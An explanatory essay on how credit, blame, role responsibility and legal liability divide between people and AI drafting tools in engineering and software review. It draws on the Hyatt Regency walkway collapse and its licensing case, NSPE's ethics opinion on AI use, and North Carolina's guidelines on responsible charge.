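# Credit and Responsibility in Design Teams of People and AI

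## What there is to divide when an AI proposes and a person approves

In a propose-and-approve arrangement, an AI system produces a design, calculation, document or code change, and a person accepts, alters or rejects it. Many architecture, engineering and software offices now work this way. The approver is the person whose seal, signature or click lets the work go ahead. This arrangement raises the question of who deserves credit for good work and who is responsible for its faults. Philosophers have written about the faults of automated systems for decades, but less about credit, which became a pressing question once AI systems could produce the kind of work that earns people praise.

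Suppose an AI system in a structural engineer's office drafts a beam schedule, the table of a building's beams, with their sizes and reinforcement, from which the builder orders steel. The system works from the architect's model and the office's notes on loading. The engineer looks through the draft, changes two entries, accepts the rest and applies a seal, the stamp by which a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for a document. The draft treats one floor as ordinary office space, but the client plans to fill it with archive shelving, which weighs far more. The engineer does not notice, and two years later the floor sags and the owner has to close it.

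Software teams commonly use pull requests for the same arrangement. A programmer or an AI agent makes changes on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main code alone. As GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* explains, the programmer or agent then opens a pull request to ask others to review the changes, and it displays the differences between the branch and the main code. Reviewers discuss the proposal and can comment on specific lines, and the author revises the branch in response. Someone with the authority then merges the branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, pull requests help a team catch problems before they reach the main code, discuss and improve changes together, and keep a record of what changed and why.

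### Cause, duty, blame and liability

Calling someone responsible for the sagging floor can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety, in the sense of having a duty, and for the loss, in the sense of causing it. A court later found the captain legally responsible, while the captain kept insisting that the winter storms were responsible. Johnson retells the story for readers in science and engineering in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, and adds blameworthiness to Hart's list.

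Causal responsibility does not require fault. In the beam example, the AI system has it because it entered the wrong load. The engineer has it too, because the schedule would not have been used without the engineer's seal. An assistant who left the archive out of the notes may also have it.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, regardless of who did the drafting. Here it belongs to the engineer, because US rules require anyone who seals a document to have been in responsible charge of the work, exercising direct control and personal engineering judgment.

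Blame has stricter conditions. On Johnson's account, a person deserves blame if they could understand and control their own behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do or neglected a duty, and so caused the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, adds a reason to leave present AI systems out of consideration. It treats the capacity to feel the effects of blame or praise as a precondition of moral responsibility, and machines lack that capacity. The blame for the floor may therefore fall on the engineer, for skimming, and may also fall on a manager who allowed twenty minutes for a check that needed a day.

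Legal liability determines who must pay for damage or repair it. It often falls on whoever is to blame, but the owner's claim may be against the engineer's employer. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

Credit is recognition for good work, including praise, a named role, authorship and inventorship. Someone can receive credit without having a share in any of the other things being divided. If the floor had held and the building had won a prize for using very little steel, the firm might have received the prize and the engineer the praise, even though the AI system proposed the beam sizes that saved steel and a junior colleague had the idea of asking for them.

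### The responsibility gap and its critics

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody has enough control over what they do. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from its specification. Otherwise, an operator who runs it as the manual directs is responsible, because the manual describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control. Learning systems don't fit this division. Nobody writes out the rules inside a neural network, so even its makers can only infer from tests what it has learned, and a system that keeps learning in use continues to change after they release it. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business, in a way the manufacturer could not have predicted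 or prevented.

Matthias considered a propose-and-approve arrangement as a remedy in a footnote about a program that identifies lung cancer cells. A human expert would verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. Matthias dismissed the idea because the program's makers intended it for places without such experts; if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". That reasoning does not fit a design office, which has experts and uses AI to save their drafting time. But Matthias also held that supervision fails when the machine has information the supervisor lacks, works too fast for a person to follow, or costs too much to supervise. An engineer who receives more sheets in a day than anyone could read is in much the same position as the owner of the lift, even if the engineer seals them.

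The strongest argument against a responsibility gap is that people can still be responsible for harm that happens after they lose control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer at the moment of the collision, but few people would accept that as an excuse, because the driver knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. On this view, responsibility depends on whether a person helped cause the harm, made their own decision, and knew or should have known what might follow. A person who uses an AI system can meet all these conditions without being able to predict the particular accident, as long as accidents of that kind were foreseeable. For example, an engineer knows that an AI-drafted schedule may contain a wrong load, so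 being surprised by such an error is not an excuse.

The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It also accepts that responsibility comes in degrees. If a soldier approves a target found by a drone and kills the wrong person because the drone was defective, the soldier is still responsible, but most people would consider them less responsible than a soldier who picked the target and fired a pistol. The argument is harder to apply to employees because it holds responsible whoever chose to run the risk. In the beam example, that may be the partner who bought the drafting tool and set the deadline, more than the engineer who had to use the tool.

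Matthias found no one responsible, but Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), finds too many people responsible. Kiener asks who must answer for a harm, meaning who owes the victims an explanation and an acknowledgement. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver would still wrong the family by dismissing the death as nothing to do with him. If the lorry drives itself, the people who might have to answer for a death include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

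Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. Even if Kiener is right, the result covers only part of what Matthias meant by responsibility, which included both the duty to explain oneself and exposure to resentment or praise. A driver who owes an explanation may deserve no resentment. The wider debate is also unsettled. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the gap altogether, while Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that such gaps occur and argues that some of them are welcome.

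### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who does not deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In Elish's cases, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

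One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

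Aviation rules can produce the same result through the way they define a working autopilot. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that because the autopilot had met its certification standard, only the pilots were left as a possible point of failure. A design office could put approvers in a similar position by classing every AI draft as only a suggestion, which would make the approver responsible for any error that reached the building site.

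Elish does not find a crumple zone in every automated system. When software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the malfunction, and months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability. Unlike pilots, people who approve designs normally have more than a few minutes to decide, and they can refuse before anyone builds anything. How unfair it is to blame them depends on how much time and information they had, and on whether their employer would have tolerated a refusal.

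### What counts as a check

Rubber-stamping is approving work without a check that could have led to its rejection. UK data protection law makes a similar distinction. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the rules on automated decisions do not apply where a human reviews a decision and has the discretion to alter it, rather than rubber-stamping what the machine determined. But discretion alone does not ensure a real check, since an engineer with full authority to reject a beam schedule may approve it without opening the file.

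Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), which also uses the term for too little trust in machines, gives an example of too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an advanced automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Neither ship disputed the cruiser's identification, because their captains assumed that the cruiser's system had provided better information.

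Rubber-stamping and automation bias can each occur without the other, though lawyers tend to mention them together, as Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025* does. An engineer short of time may distrust a drafting tool but approve its output without checking it. Another may recalculate a beam by hand, get a different answer and still accept the tool's.

Whether a poor check amounts to negligence depends on the standard of care, the level of care that a reasonably competent member of the profession would take in the same circumstances. That level is hard to state when a technology is new. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than expected. Worms were then so unfamiliar that one could reasonably ask whether the programmer had been negligent, but that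 unfamiliarity would no longer be a defence. A profession new to AI drafts has the same difficulty saying how many beams in a drafted schedule a careful engineer should recalculate.

### Why credit and blame may come apart

A person can deserve blame for a result they never intended if they were reckless or negligent, but on the traditional view they deserve credit for a good result only if it took some effort, talent or sacrifice. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) applies this difference to text from large language models. A user who publishes a generated text without checking it can still deserve full blame for its errors, since carelessness is enough. If the text turns out well, the same user deserves little praise, because producing it took little skill or effort.

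Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the consequence for working life "achievement gaps". As people move from producing work to supervising the systems that produce it, useful results continue, but workers can claim fewer of them as their own achievements, though they may still have to answer for the failures.

The argument is weaker for an approver who checks well. Finding one overloaded floor in a schedule of several hundred beams takes training and patience, and an engineer who finds it has earned credit for the check, if not for the design. That credit is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong when a check succeeds. The argument is also about what people deserve, so experiments are needed to show whether observers assign praise and blame this way.

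Some institutions deliberately tie credit to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that an author be accountable for all aspects of a paper, and *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list language models as authors because a model cannot meet that condition. Porsdam Mann and colleagues agree that a model should not be an author, but would acknowledge its substantial contributions as they would a person's.

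That requires disclosure, which means telling clients, reviewers or the public about the use of AI in the work. Disclosure helps people assign both responsibility and credit. Reviewers who know that a model wrote a passage can examine it more closely, and readers can judge how much credit the human authors deserve. At a minimum, Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to state whether, how and why they used a model, and to include the prompts and generated text in an appendix. They followed this rule themselves after using ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document. They would exempt minor uses, such as generating a title or shortening a few sentences. Such an exemption would be harder to write for engineers, because changing one number in a beam schedule can determine whether a floor holds.

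## The Hyatt Regency walkways: an engineer approves another firm's change

Engineers approved other people's proposals long before AI. On a steel building, the structural engineer draws the frame. The fabricator, the company that cuts and joins the steel, then makes shop drawings of each piece. The fabricator may propose changes, and the engineer reviews the shop drawings before work starts. In 1979 a fabricator in Kansas City, Missouri, changed the rods meant to hold up two walkways in a new hotel, the Hyatt Regency, and the engineers approved the change without calculating its effect. On 17 July 1981, a year after the hotel opened, both walkways fell into a crowded lobby during a tea dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured about 200.

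Three walkways crossed the lobby, an atrium about 50 feet high. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. The third-floor walkway hung to one side on its own rods and did not fall. At the mayor's request, the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the cause. Its team weighed the debris, tested replicas of the failed parts and estimated how many people were on the walkways from television footage shot minutes before the collapse. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) reported the results in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*.

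### What the change did to the load

Three hollow steel beams, called box beams, supported each walkway along its length. Near each end of a beam, a vertical hanger rod passed through a hole, and the beam rested on a nut and washer on the rod. These connections failed when the nuts and washers pulled through the beams.

In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the ceiling, through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam, so the connection at each beam supported only that floor's walkway. The fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams. The upper rods carried the same total weight as before, but the connections at the fourth-floor beams now had to support both walkways. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one holds on to the upper one's legs instead, the upper person's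 grip has to support them both.

The loads in the investigators' report allow a simple calculation, in kips (one kip is 1,000 pounds of force). On paper, a typical span of the fourth-floor walkway weighed 16.5 kips, and the design had to allow for another 24.1 kips of people. Each box beam carried half of the span on either side of it, which adds up to one full span, and divided that load between two connections:

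(16.5 + 24.1) ÷ 2 = 20.3 kips per connection

This was the design load at both levels with unbroken rods. Splitting the rods made each fourth-floor connection also carry the load from the connection below it, which raised its design load to 40.7 kips.

The building code required a margin above the design load. Marshall and colleagues multiplied the design load by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that could apply, and compared the result with the strength they estimated from their tests.

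| Fourth-floor connection | Design load (kips) | Strength required by code (kips) | Estimated strength (kips) | Share of required strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first designed, one rod | 20.3 | 33.9 | 20.5 | 60% |
| As built, two rods | 40.7 | 68 | 18.6 | 27% |

The original connection was therefore already too weak, and the change made it much weaker. The walkways could barely support their own weight, which put about 18.9 kips on the most heavily loaded connection. Its estimated strength was 18.2 kips, give or take about 2. The people on the two walkways that evening, 63 at most, added 2.5 kips there. Once one connection failed, the others had no spare strength to carry its load. The investigators found that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role.

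They also concluded that the original design, although it violated the building code, would have held that evening. The heaviest load on a second-floor connection was about 11.5 kips, and a connection of the original type could carry about 20.5 kips. The engineers had made an error in their own drawings and then approved a change that made it fatal.

### How the change passed through review

The structural engineering firm, later called G.C.E. International, was part of Jack Gillum's practice. Gillum was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for the structural design, and he sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, another engineer at the firm, ran the project from day to day. The fabricator was Havens Steel Company.

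The trouble began with drawings that did not make clear which firm was to design the box-beam connections. Duncan later testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design them. But his drawings left out the loads a fabricator would have needed, as Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, explained in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014). Havens took the connections on the drawings to be finished designs. Each firm left the calculation to the other, though either could have done it.

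Early in 1979 Havens proposed using two rods, because the original design would have required threading along the length of each long rod. Texas A&M University's teaching case *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017) reports that Havens testified under oath to having telephoned the engineers for approval, while G.C.E. denied receiving any such call. Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, writes that the engineer agreed by telephone on the understanding that a written request would follow, but it never did. The Missouri Court of Appeals later accepted that Duncan had approved the change and recommended it to the architect. Duncan admitted that he had not done the work needed to confirm that the change was safe.

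Havens then became too busy to finish the shop drawings and passed them to an outside detailer, a specialist in such drawings. According to Hoke, the detailer saw the two-rod connection on the unfinished sheets, assumed that someone had already designed it, and did no calculations.

G.C.E. received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, with a request to hurry, and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. A technician had checked sizes and materials but not calculated the strength of the connections. The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of special connections like these. Hoke mentions that the structural engineer spot-checked parts of the drawings, but the evidence at the hearing showed that nobody had spot-checked this connection. Gillum said he had relied on his project engineer and design team.

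The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the shop drawings without calculating the load on this connection, although the calculation takes only a few lines. Having three reviewers did not help, because each could assume that someone else had done it.

The stamps recorded that these firms had reviewed the drawings. Design professionals have sometimes left the word "approved" off such stamps, hoping to avoid liability, but Quatman warned in a trade newsletter that courts often treat "reviewed" as meaning "approved". In a 2017 Iowa case, the words "Furnish as Submitted" also counted as approval. The wording could have made little practical difference at the Hyatt, where the contract called for "review and approval" and the specifications barred any work until the structural engineer had approved the shop drawings for it, so Havens was free to build once the stamped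 sheets came back.

The engineers had another chance that October, when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. Gillum promised the owner a thorough design check, and G.C.E. committed to examining all the steel connections, not just those in the roof. G.C.E. then assured the owner and architect in its reports that the whole atrium was safe. The architect's daily log for 30 October contains a report that steelworkers were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a remark by the team inspecting the atrium connections. That team had been hired mainly to explain the roof failure, and its contract did not require it to check other parts of the design.

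The owner also had a part in this. G.C.E. testified that it had asked three times for a representative on site during construction, and that the owner did not agree because of the cost. A representative might have noticed the split rods, but would have needed a calculation to recognize the danger.

### The defence from custom

In the disciplinary case that followed, Gillum argued that structural engineers customarily left the design of steel-to-steel connections to the fabricator and were entitled to rely on the result. He said the connection on the original drawings was only conceptual. He also said that he was responsible for about ten associate engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, and could not personally oversee every detail of 60 or 70 projects.

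The defence had some basis in practice, since fabricators did design connections and a large engineering office could not function if one person had to repeat every calculation. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected the argument in January 1988, in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors*. Rechtien sets out the court's reasons.

The main reason was a Missouri statute that made an engineer who sealed plans responsible for "the entire engineering project and all documents connected therewith", which included the shop drawings. The engineer was responsible for the connections whether or not he had designed them. Custom could not transfer this legal responsibility, even if it decided who did the work. Gillum had accepted the responsibility by signing the contract and using his seal.

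The court also faulted Gillum and Duncan for their own omissions. Duncan had approved the change without confirming that it was acceptable and had never reviewed the shop drawings. Gillum had not made sure that the designs were sound before sealing them, or that the shop drawings were adequately reviewed. The firm's internal rule about special connections became evidence against the firm because it showed that the engineers knew these connections needed to be checked.

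The court justified its finding of gross negligence by tying the required level of care to the harm a mistake could do. An omission might pass for inadvertence on a harmless part, but the court considered it conscious indifference here because the walkway hung above a crowded lobby. Rechtien suspects that the number of deaths also influenced the judges, even though it should not determine how negligent an engineer was. But the danger of hanging a walkway over a lobby was obvious in 1979, so the court's standard did not depend on hindsight.

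Gillum had control over the review, so he is not a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. His firm had the drawings for ten days and could have refused them, and he had far more say over its workload than a junior employee would. The case against Duncan is also strong, since he had personally vouched for the change. The technician is a better example, having been given only a limited check of drawings that did not show the connections in detail. However, the licensing case was not brought against the technician.

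### Penalties and settlements

Missouri's licensing board had filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative judge issued 442 pages of findings in November 1985, holding that there was cause to discipline Gillum, Duncan and G.C.E. for gross negligence, among other grounds. The board revoked both engineers' licences in January 1986, and G.C.E. lost its authority to practise. According to a 1988 order from the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing, Alabama then revoked Gillum's registration, and he surrendered it in Colorado and Wisconsin. Both engineers later practised in other states.

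The appeal court upheld the Missouri penalties and treated Gillum's refusal to accept responsibility for the connections as unprofessional conduct in itself.

The American Society of Civil Engineers, which controls membership but not licences, was more lenient. Its conduct committee held that the seal made Gillum responsible for every element of the structural design and recommended expelling him. The society's board instead suspended him for three years, finding him "vicariously responsible", meaning answerable for what others had done, but not guilty of gross negligence. The society and the court agreed that he had role responsibility for the connection but disagreed about blame, because the court regarded the failure to secure a proper review as Gillum's own fault as well as his staff's.

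The other parties faced claims for money. According to Texas A&M University, many lawsuits were settled out of court and a number of firms went bankrupt. A settlement pays a claimant without requiring a judge to divide the fault among the owner, contractor, architect and fabricator. Missouri's licensing board regulated architects, engineers and land surveyors, so it had no licence to take from a steel fabricator. The public findings of fault therefore concentrated on the engineers, though other firms had also handled the drawings.

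### What the ruling establishes about approval

Under *Duncan*, an engineer who seals a design cannot escape responsibility for it by delegating the work or citing trade custom. The engineer may have someone else draft a connection or calculate its strength, but must still make sure that the design is sound and that someone competent has checked it. Current US rules also require engineers to be in responsible charge of any work they seal, including work drafted with AI.

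The decision interpreted only one state's statute, in a disciplinary case. The engineers had argued that they could not be disciplined for the poor design of the hanger rods, because the rods had not broken. The court replied that whether a particular failing caused the collapse was irrelevant to discipline, though it would matter in a negligence suit. Even so, *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, part of a Missouri legal treatise, notes that claimants in civil cases often cite *Duncan* to argue that a seal alone creates a duty to them. That argument goes beyond what the court had to decide, which was whether the engineers should keep their licences.

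The case also differs from one involving AI because Havens, the company that proposed the change, could be questioned and sued. It could explain why it wanted two rods and give sworn evidence about the disputed telephone call, and people harmed by the collapse could seek compensation from it. An AI drafting tool cannot testify or pay damages. An injured person might sue the tool's supplier, but the supplier would usually have played no part in the project and might be unable to explain how a particular change came about unless the design office had kept a record.

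## The engineer's seal on AI-drafted reports and plans

An engineer who seals an AI-drafted document takes responsibility for it, just as Gillum did for drawings that other people had prepared. How closely the engineer must be involved in the drafting is less clear. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body that does not issue licences, addressed the question in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2). This opinion by its Board of Ethical Review is about a hypothetical engineer who checked one AI-drafted document carefully and another hardly at all.

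### One engineer, two drafts

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had two jobs for Client W. One was a report on an organic compound that regulators and scientists had begun to treat as a contaminant, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site A had observed for over a year. The other was to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had relied on a supervisor, Engineer B, to review drafts. B had recently retired, so A turned to AI software for the report and an AI drafting tool for the plans. The drafting tool was new to the market, and A had never used it.

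For the report, A entered the client's information, refined the prompts a few times and received a first draft. A then checked the key facts against journal articles, used a search engine to check whether the phrasing matched existing text, and changed some of the wording. A marked the report as a draft, sealed it and sent it to the client without mentioning AI. A gave the plans only a cursory review, made a few adjustments to suit the site, and again did not mention AI.

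Client W found the report satisfactory but thought it read as if two people had written it. The introduction was exceptionally polished, while the section on the groundwater data needed small edits for grammar and clarity. The plans had some misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required, so the client told A to revise them.

### The board's three answers

The board first considered A's use of AI for the report and found it partly ethical. A was competent in the subject and had checked the text much as one would check an intern's draft. Using AI to help with writing was not deceptive in itself. But A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, and the report lacked citations to technical authorities.

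The board's reasoning on confidentiality is weak. It treated uploading the information to an "open-source interface" as equivalent to putting it in the public domain. Open source means that anyone may inspect and reuse a program's code. An engineer who runs such a program on an office computer discloses nothing, while a closed commercial service may keep whatever its customers type in. Whether confidentiality was breached depends on where the data went and who could read it, and the facts of the case do not establish either.

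On the plans, the board held that using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that A's misuse of it was, because A failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing and delivering the work. On the third question, the board decided that A did not have to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider disclosing AI use when it plays a significant role in the final product.

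The board applied these clauses of the society's code:

| Clause | Duty | Finding on the report | Finding on the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.1 | Put public safety first | No breach found | Errors could have created hazards |
| I.2, II.2.a | Work only within one's competence | Met | A was not incompetent |
| I.5 | Avoid deceptive acts | Met | No separate finding |
| II.1.c | Keep client information confidential | Breached | No separate finding |
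| II.2.b | Sign only documents prepared under one's direction and control | Met | A risked a breach |
| III.8.a | Obey licensing law | No breach found | Breached |
| III.9 | Give credit where it is due | Citations missing; AI use warranted disclosure | AI use warranted disclosure |

The board also drew on its older opinions about computers. In Case 90-6, it had decided that an engineer could ethically seal documents made with a computer-aided drafting and design system, whether the engineer prepared them or directed and controlled the people who did. The board named AI as the next step and warned that engineers might use such systems as a crutch. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose sellers promised that even someone who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking on "Highways". The engineer then began offering design services in a field where he or she had no experience,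 and the board found this unethical.

Unlike the buyer of the CD-ROM, Engineer A had the training to recognise a missing safety feature, but A did not look closely enough to notice it.

### Whether reviewing a finished draft is enough

NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone has prepared them, "without involvement in the design and development process", does not count. A strict reading would rule out a common way of using AI, in which an engineer asks for a complete draft, checks it and seals it. Yet the board accepted that A had direction and control over a report produced in roughly this way.

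One way to reconcile the two is to apply the exclusion only to engineers who had no part in the work before the draft arrived. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year, gathered the information and guided the draft with prompts. The client's remark about two authors also suggests that A may have written the groundwater analysis and the AI mostly the background.

But A was involved in the plans in a similar way, having gathered the information, entered it into the tool and adjusted the result. The main difference the board identified was how thoroughly A checked each document, and by NSPE's own definition even a thorough check is not enough without earlier involvement. The board also judged the two documents by different tests, asking whether the report was under A's direction and control but applying the full definition of responsible charge only to the plans. It did not say whether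 the report would have passed the stricter test.

The opinion's comparison with an intern offers a more workable standard. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and constraints, questions the intern's recommendations, and accepts the results only after understanding them. For the plans, A could have listed the local safety requirements at the start, given the list to the drafting tool, and checked the drawings against it. A could also have asked for a basic layout and settled it before requesting detailed drawings. A would then have made some of the main decisions before the tool produced a finished draft.

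The final review matters more when an AI tool drafts the work than when an intern does. An intern has some training and has thought about the dimensions they chose, but the reviewing engineer may be the first person to think about a dimension chosen by a drafting tool. The board also expected responsible charge to include mentorship and critical discussion, which it said AI could not replicate. An engineer can question an AI system about its draft, but the reply may be a plausible justification composed afterwards rather than an account of how the system arrived at the dimension.

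### Whether to tell the client

The board's discussion of disclosure conflicts with its conclusion. In the discussion, it cited Case 83-3, where it emphasised that engineers must acknowledge significant contributions by others. It accepted that AI is not a human contributor but said that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under clause III.9. In the conclusion, it compared AI to other design software and found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose its use.

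Clause III.9 is mandatory, since it says that engineers "shall give credit" to those to whom it is due. A therefore had to disclose AI's contribution if the clause covers it, but otherwise the clause gives no reason for disclosure. Near the start of the opinion, the board asked whether AI was a new tool in the engineer's toolbox or "something more". It treats AI as something more in its discussion but as a tool in its conclusion.

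The conclusion is easier to defend as a reading of a clause about credit. The clause protects people who would otherwise lose recognition for their work, and a drafting tool has no career or reputation to protect. Disclosure can still matter because it helps other people check the work. Engineers often name the analysis software behind a calculation so that a reviewer can repeat it, without meaning to credit the software. If Client W had known that an unfamiliar AI tool drafted the plans, W might have examined them sooner or more closely, or asked how A had reviewed them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues make a similar argument for disclosing AI-written text in research.

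If engineers had to disclose their use of AI, some might use the notice to shift the work of checking onto the client, who has paid for a sealed design and may be unable to judge it. A general notice would also become less informative as AI features spread through ordinary design software. A client would learn more from a short statement of which parts an AI drafted and how the engineer checked them.

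A's silence about using AI also affected credit. Client W admired the introduction and had no reason to think that software had written it. The board did not consider this deceptive, because A had not misrepresented any qualification or technical expertise. That is reasonable if the client was paying for engineering judgment, not prose. It would be harder to accept if A had won the commission with a sample of AI-written prose. Under the board's conclusion, a client who wants to know about AI use should require disclosure in the contract.

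### Reproducing the work without AI

State boards grant and revoke licences, so their views carry more legal weight than a society's ethics opinion. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies the state's existing rule on responsible charge to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must have direct control, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The guidelines also call for involvement in both the work in progress and the final product, so they are less permissive than Case 24-2 towards an engineer who first sees the work when it is finished.

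Whether an engineer can meet the reproduction requirement depends on what "output" means. No engineer could reproduce the exact wording of an AI-drafted report, but a competent one could write another report with the same findings. The engineer may use conventional software to do this, since it is independent of AI.

A simple beam presents no difficulty. If it spans a length *L* between two supports and carries an even load *w* per foot, the greatest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load tends to bend the beam, is:

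*M* = *wL*² ÷ 8

A 30-foot beam carrying 2 kips per foot has a maximum moment of 225 kip-feet. An engineer can confirm this in a minute. But if archive shelving will raise the load to 4 kips per foot, the maximum moment is 450 kip-feet, and an engineer who repeats the calculation with the original load will get the same wrong answer. Reproducing a calculation can expose errors in it but not in the assumptions behind it. The North Carolina guidelines address assumptions separately, by limiting engineers to data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete.

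Optimisation results can be hard to reproduce. Suppose an AI system looks for the lightest safe steel frame for a building with 30 groups of members, and each group can use any of 40 standard sizes. There are 40³⁰ possible frames, or about 10⁴⁸, far too many to test. Optimisation programs, including those written long before today's AI, search a small part of that range, often with some randomness, so two runs may produce different frames. An engineer may therefore be unable to repeat the search, but can put the chosen frame through a conventional structural analysis and compare the force in each member with its strength. That check can show that the frame meets the code but not that it is the lightest possible, which matters if the engineer has promised the client the lightest frame or wants credit for saving steel.

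How an engineer can check a simulation depends on what the AI did. If it only prepared the input file for a conventional groundwater model, the engineer can inspect the file and run the model again without AI. Some AI systems instead learn from earlier simulations to predict the result directly, which is much faster. Suppose such a system compares 10,000 layouts of pumping wells, and a conventional simulation of each layout takes two hours. Simulating them all would take 20,000 hours, more than two years on one computer. Simulating only the chosen layout under ten demanding conditions would take a feasible 20 hours, but the engineer has to decide which conditions are demanding, and the AI system may have rejected a better layout, which this check would not reveal.

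The requirement is therefore workable if it covers the claim the engineer is sealing, such as "this frame meets the code" or "these wells will contain the contaminant", but often unworkable if it covers the whole search that led there. The guidelines do not specify which. Elsewhere they require the engineer to be able to understand, replicate and "if necessary" reproduce results, without distinguishing replication from reproduction. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation for licensees by the board's assistant executive director, shortens the requirement to "Work must be reproducible without AI", which leaves the same question open.

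The requirement also concerns ability, which an engineer can have without using. Engineer A could probably have drawn the groundwater plans without AI, and would then have met this part of the guidelines while still missing the safety features. The guidelines' separate instruction to regularly review and validate AI outputs addresses that failure more directly. Requiring the ability is more useful for keeping engineers out of work they cannot judge, as in the CD-ROM case. Evans tells licensees that they cannot use AI to expand their competence. An engineer who lets software do every calculation for years may also lose the ability without noticing.

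### Proof of responsible charge

In North Carolina, licensees have the burden of showing that they were in responsible charge. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors expects them to keep calculations, drawings, data inputs and outputs, and records of how they assessed the AI tool and validated its results. These records could protect a careful engineer who missed an obscure fault, but they could also show that an engineer accepted a 200-sheet drawing set ten minutes after receiving it.

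The state's rules allow two or more professionals to certify the same work if each notes under the seal which subject he or she is responsible for, as a structural engineer and an electrical engineer might do on a set of plans. An engineer cannot divide responsibility with an AI tool this way, because only a licensee can hold a seal and the licensee remains fully responsible however much the AI contributed.

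This could leave a junior engineer in Elish's moral crumple zone if an employer demands a seal on more AI-drafted sheets than anyone could check. North Carolina's rules offer some protection. Evans explains that they bind firms as well as individuals, so the board can also act against a firm. They also require engineers to act when someone overrules their professional judgment and endangers the public, including by notifying the employer, the client and the authorities. That gives a junior engineer a formal reason to object, although objecting may still put their job at risk.

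The board's complaint figures do not show how often AI is involved. The board had 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and Evans's presentation divides them by who was accused and who complained, not by subject. The public brought 47% of the engineering cases. A client who does not know that an AI drafted bad plans would probably complain about them without mentioning AI, so even a breakdown by subject might miss such cases. Investigations of licensees also remain confidential until the board issues a citation.

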